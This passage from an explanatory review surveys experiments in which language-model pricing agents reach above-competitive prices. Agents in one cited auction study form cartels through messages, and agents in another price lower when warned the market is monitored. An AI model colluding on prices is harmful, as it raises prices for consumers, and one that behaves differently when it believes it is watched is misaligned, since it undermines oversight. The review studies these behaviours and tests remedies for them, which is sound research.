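Implantation measures an agent's own next price, whereas the forced deviation test measured the rival's response and whether the price cut was profitable. An agent might keep its price high to avoid a price war that its rival would never have started, and implantation could not reveal this.

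For the rival's response, Fish and colleagues rely on a regression, a statistical estimate of how prices in one period depend on those in the period before. It covers the last 200 periods of the GPT-4 runs and has this form:

price now = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price

Under the profit prompt, a is 0.484 and b is 0.103. Under the undercutting prompt, a is 0.280 and b is 0.022, which is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Both values of b are positive, so an agent tends to charge less after its rival has charged less. Because a is also positive, the change fades over several periods. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments, and say the response is steeper under the profit prompt, which led to higher prices.

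But ordinary competition produces the same sign. In this market, a seller that simply chose its most profitable price given its rival's last price would lower its own by about 0.4 for each 1 the rival cut. That response involves no punishment, yet it is about four times as strong as the larger estimate.

A response of 0.103 also looks too weak to deter a price cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.60 for one period, which is close to the most profitable cut. Its profit rises from 32.7 to 36.3 in that period. If the rival follows the regression, it charges about 1.78 in the next period and then gradually raises its price again. Those slightly lower prices cost the first seller about 2.1, less than the 3.7 it gained. In the 2020 paper, the rival's price fell by more than ten times as much.

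This calculation is only a rough guide, because the regression averages over ordinary periods and a language model might react much more sharply to a sudden large price cut. The researchers could test this directly by forcing such a cut, since they can already return a run to any period.

### When the two prompts met

Fish and colleagues also ran 21 markets in which one GPT-4 agent had the profit prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt. Both agents charged supracompetitive prices. The agent with the profit prompt charged less than it would have against a copy of itself, but it still charged more and earned less than the agent with the undercutting prompt.

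This fits poorly with the 2020 paper, whose agents played near-optimally and missed almost no profit. Prices above the monopoly level are even harder to reconcile with that result, because two sellers charging them could both earn more by lowering their prices. Researchers cannot check a language model's strategy as exactly as a Q-learning table, because the model's price depends on 100 periods of history and on free-text notes. But the evidence so far suggests that the high prices result partly from habit or caution, as well as from strategy.

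The result also weakens one of the arguments for using language models. In the 2025 slides, the researchers doubt that firms would adopt Q-learning, because it takes a long time to train and rivals can easily exploit it, and they suggest that language models avoid both problems. They have a strong case on training time. On exploitation, an earlier version of the paper found that GPT-4 earned more than a Q-learning rival, but that rival was still pricing at random. Against another language model, a firm could do worse than its rival because of a few sentences in its prompt.

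An agent that undercuts its rival can earn more than the rival but less than it would by cooperating. Two agents with the profit prompt each earned close to 33.75. Under the demand formula, a seller can earn more than that by undercutting only while its rival charges more than about 1.74. A firm that switched to the undercutting prompt would therefore gain only if the other agent kept its price above that level, and the profit-prompt agents did lower their prices when they faced an undercutter.

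## Whether high prices survive different models, more sellers and unequal information

Every seller in the 2020 paper was a Q-learner, but real competitors may buy software from different suppliers and give it different goals and data. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested whether language models still reach high prices under such conditions. Most used the 2020 paper's market and agents that, like those of Fish and colleagues, see past prices but cannot talk to each other.

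The lack of communication matters because the 2020 claim concerns sellers that coordinate through prices alone. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes auctions in which three buyers and three sellers could exchange messages over eight rounds. The agents formed cartels, although their prompts explained only how to send messages and let them stay silent. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, cite work by Wu and colleagues in which agents reached high prices within 400 rounds without communication and agreed on prices within 30 rounds when they could communicate. Agreeing on prices by message is closer to an ordinary cartel than to tacit collusion, so the evidence below comes from agents that could not send messages.

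### A seller that ignores the future

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, start from a standard model of tacit collusion. Two sellers charge a high price, and if either cuts to the competitive price, both stay there for good. A seller keeps to the high price only if its discount factor δ is at least

threshold = (profit from cutting − profit from cooperating) / (profit from cutting − competitive profit)

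In the 2020 market, a seller earns 0.338 when both sellers charge the monopoly price, 0.368 when it undercuts a rival that keeps its price high, and 0.223 under competition. The threshold for the discount factor δ, which measures patience, is therefore about 0.21. Both sellers must reach it for collusion to last, but they need not be equally patient. For example, sellers with δ of 0.5 and 0.95 would both reach it.

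To test this, Keppo and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter open version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave each agent a δ of either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (impatient). They ran each pairing 10 times, ending each run when the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. The last column below shows the profit gain Δ, calculated from the demand formula, if both sellers charged the average price.

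| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price | Approximate Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.90 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |

Prices moved as the theory predicts, but the table doesn't show that a difference in patience lowers them. Two impatient sellers charged less than a mixed pair, so the presence of an impatient seller brought the price down. Testing a pair with unequal δ in which both sellers passed the threshold would separate the two explanations.

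The mixed pair also kept about half of the possible profit gain. The threat of punishment cannot explain this, because it would not deter an agent told to ignore the future. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. The impatient agent's most profitable reply would have been about 1.55, but charging more reduced its profit by less than 1 percent. Much of the remaining price rise therefore looks like ordinary price-following, in which one seller prices high and the other profits by charging slightly less.

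Keppo and colleagues repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per pairing. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, and the price fell to 2.00 when one was impatient. They count this as support for their prediction. But the monopoly price is about 1.93, so the patient pair charged more than the price that maximizes joint profit. By the demand formula, Δ would be about 0.14 if both sellers charged 2.31 and about 0.96 if both charged 2.00. Mixing patient and impatient agents therefore lowered the price but probably brought the sellers closer to the highest joint profit. Two impatient GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.05, barely above cost and far below the most profitable price even for a single period, which suggests they misjudged the task.

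### Hiding rivals' prices

A seller that cannot see its rival's prices may fail to notice a price cut and so fail to punish it. In Keppo and colleagues' model, the rival detects a cut with probability m, and the threshold becomes

threshold = gain from cutting / (gain from cutting + m × loss from punishment)

The gain is the extra profit in the period of the price cut, and the loss is cooperative profit minus competitive profit. With the profits above, the threshold rises from 0.21 when the rival always detects a cut to about 0.57 when it detects one in five.

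When one of two patient agents had no access to its rival's past prices, the average price fell to 1.58. In the run described in detail, the uninformed agent held its price at 1.60 while the informed agent settled at 1.55. The uninformed agent could in principle have detected the lower price from its own sales. Demand in this market doesn't fluctuate, so if its sales fell while its own price stayed the same, its rival must have lowered its price.

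Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, changed what both sellers could see. They started with two agents modelled on those of Fish and colleagues, which charged roughly the monopoly price, and ran each variation five times. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the gap between the agents' price and the competitive price. Replacing the period-by-period history with a summary had a similar effect. When they combined both changes and had the agents choose a range of prices with probabilities every 50 periods, only 13 percent of the gap remained. Choosing a range of prices made little difference on its own, so the information available to the agents seems to have mattered more than whether they chose a single price or a range.

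In both studies, less information lowered prices when the agents were otherwise alike. Limiting information may not protect buyers when the agents are set up differently. Bichler and colleagues also studied a market in which every buyer chooses the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's prices still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. It usually charged less than its better-informed rival and earned 71 percent of the joint profit in the last 100 periods, while prices remained well above the competitive level.

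### Markets that mix models

*Who Leads and Who Collects*, by Jun Yeong Lee, keeps the instructions and information the same and changes the language model. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Reasoning was switched off or set to its minimum. Every market had four sellers, for which the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50 periods. A run counted as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those 50.

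| Sellers | Profit gain Δ | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
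| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixed markets had an average Δ of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of models mattered much more. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, before seeing any market data. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped moving in the markets without GPT agents. Lee argues that Gemini agents' high opening prices keep the whole market's prices higher. That fits the pattern, although none of the seven mixing effects is significant on the study's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

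The market with one agent of each model is the best evidence that variety lowers prices. However, it includes a GPT agent, and markets with GPT agents rarely settled, regardless of the other models in them. A market of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek agents would show whether three different models are enough to lower prices.

Lee's results also cast doubt on the idea that punishment sustains high prices. With three rivals at the monopoly price, a seller that cuts to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Yet after period 30, agents that were newly undercut lowered their own prices in the next period only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the model. Claude and Gemini agents, which had the highest Δ in single-model markets, responded least. They had responded about half the time in the first 30 periods, so their early price cuts may have made rivals wary of undercutting them. Agents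 might have responded more strongly to large price cuts, but Lee did not force any.

Model size made little difference to prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiments either. A 32-billion-parameter agent paired with a 14-billion-parameter one reached 1.78, almost the price of two large agents, but took 458 periods instead of 195. Lee also cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as matching pairs in a market where sellers choose quantities. Studies seem to disagree about whether differences between sellers break up collusion largely because they varied different things. Prices fell when one seller had a different goal or less information, while using a different language model could raise or lower them.

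Pairing a language model with a Q-learner comes closest to the question that the 2020 paper left open. Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learners against each other and then paired one with a patient DeepSeek agent. In 10 runs, the pair never met the criterion for stable prices. After 1,000 periods, the lower of the two prices averaged 1.51 if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 if it had not. They conclude that the two kinds of algorithm cannot interpret each other's signals. Another explanation is that the Q-learner was facing an algorithm it had not trained against, since Δ fell to about 20 percent in the 2020 paper even when the unfamiliar opponent was another trained Q-learner.

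Bichler and colleagues found that a language model can exploit other learning algorithms. In 10 runs against each of four algorithms, their agent earned 71 to 72 percent of the joint profit, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still learning. But two different kinds of program can also end up at high prices. In a single run, another language-model agent faced a fixed rule that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a period without one. The agent matched the rule's price from period 3, and both reached the maximum price in period 21.

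Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, developed a standard way to compare models on such tasks, covering models released between May 2024 and November 2025. One of their tests adapts the earlier pricing experiment to measure how far a model leans towards collusion or competition. They also score each model's consistency across choices and its competence when it has a single clear goal. Newer models generally did better on both. The competence score is useful because low profit can come from either competition or bad pricing. Lee's GPT agents, for example, had a negative Δ, but their average price of 2.62 was too high to suggest competition.

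### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents, 10 times each. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level, but they compare every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so these figures understate how far prices were above it. The table instead uses benchmarks calculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

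| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price | Periods until prices converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 (lowest price in the last period) | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | Not within 1,000 |

Coordination became slower as the number of sellers grew, and with five sellers it failed by the study's criterion. But prices did not fall steadily. Three agents reached the monopoly price, which is a round number and so easy for agents to settle on separately. Four agents set prices about the same percentage above the competitive price as two agents did, but covered less of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

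In Lee's study, four Claude agents or four Gemini agents reached a higher Δ than the 56 percent that four Q-learners reached in the 2020 paper, while four DeepSeek agents reached a much lower one. With up to four sellers, the choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of sellers. Bichler and colleagues also found high prices with three and four matching agents, but they ran each market only once.

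### One model advising both sellers

Cao and Hu describe how prices can rise without punishment. Two sellers follow the recommendations of one language model, which depend on two parameters. The propensity θ is the probability that the model is in a high-price mode in a given round. The output fidelity ρ is the probability that each seller's recommendation matches that mode. When ρ is 0.5, the recommendations are entirely random, and when ρ is 1, both sellers get the same advice every time.

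If both sellers price high, each earns 2r, where r is between 1 and 2. If both price low, each earns 2. If one prices high and the other low, the low-priced seller earns 2 + r and the other earns r. With r = 1.5, each seller earns 3 when both price high and 2 when both price low. When their prices differ, the low-priced seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. A seller maximizing its own profit in a single round would always price low.

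The model's developer periodically retrains it on the sellers' results. Retraining raises θ if high recommendations have earned more on average than low ones, and lowers θ otherwise. High recommendations do well only if both sellers tend to receive them together, which requires ρ to exceed

ρ_c = (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

For r = 1.5, this threshold is about 0.79. θ falls towards zero and prices become competitive if ρ is below the threshold, but the result depends on where θ starts if ρ is above it. At ρ = 0.9, θ moves towards 0.92 if it starts above roughly 0.08, and both sellers then price high in about 75 percent of rounds. Firms often reduce the randomness of a model's output to get consistent answers, which may raise ρ unintentionally. Infrequent retraining reinforces the starting tendency because each update averages over more data, so chance has less influence.

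This differs from learned punishment because no seller reacts to its rival's past prices. A seller that ignored a high recommendation would earn 3.5 instead of 3 without retaliation, so the outcome is not collusion in the 2020 paper's sense. Cao and Hu's June 2026 revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, drops the word "collusion" from the title.

The result depends heavily on assuming that both sellers face the same mode in each round. If the model drew a mode separately for each seller, the high price would earn 2 − r less than the low one whatever θ was, and retraining would always push prices down. Two firms that query the same model share its general tendencies, but it's less clear that they share a mode in each round. Similar market data could have the same effect as a shared mode, especially if the model's output varies little. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition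 in Personalized Pricing* (2025) finds, in a model of prices tailored to each customer, that more closely correlated algorithms leave consumers worse off.

The fixed opening prices in Lee's experiment show that models can have a built-in tendency towards high prices, though nobody retrained those models on market results. His mixture of Gemini and Claude earned more than either model did alone, which fits poorly with the revised paper's conclusion that using different AI providers pushes prices towards competition. One possible reason, suggested in Cao and Hu's first version, is that models from different companies learn from much of the same text and sometimes from each other's output.

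### What brings prices down

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three remedies in two-seller markets where DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set the prices. Garra first repeated the two-prompt experiment of Fish and colleagues, with 21 runs per prompt. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but prices exceeded the monopoly level in only about 5 percent of its runs. The agents also responded to each other differently from GPT-4 agents. When a rival's price fell by 1, an agent's next price fell by 0.077 under the profit prompt and by 0.165 under the undercutting prompt. The higher prices therefore came with the weaker response, which is further evidence against punishment as their main cause.

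Garra then tested each remedy in seven runs per prompt. With the profit prompt and no remedy, the average price was 57 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24 percent. A penalty that grew with persistent overcharging reduced it to 8 percent, even though the agents saw only their lower profits and not the penalty rule.

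The largest reduction came from adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level of 1.47. The two language-model agents then averaged 1.33, below the new competitive benchmark of 1.38. This is consistent with the high prices in Keppo and colleagues' three-seller markets, because the third seller there was another patient agent that could help keep prices up, while Garra's random seller took customers but could not coordinate.

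Evidence on prompts is less consistent. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, two patient agents lowered their prices from 2.31 to 1.04. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. The models, markets and wording all differed, and Garra's prompt only mentioned monitoring, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Firms would have little reason to adopt the strongest anti-collusion prompt voluntarily, because at a price of 1.04 each seller earns about a tenth of its competitive profit.
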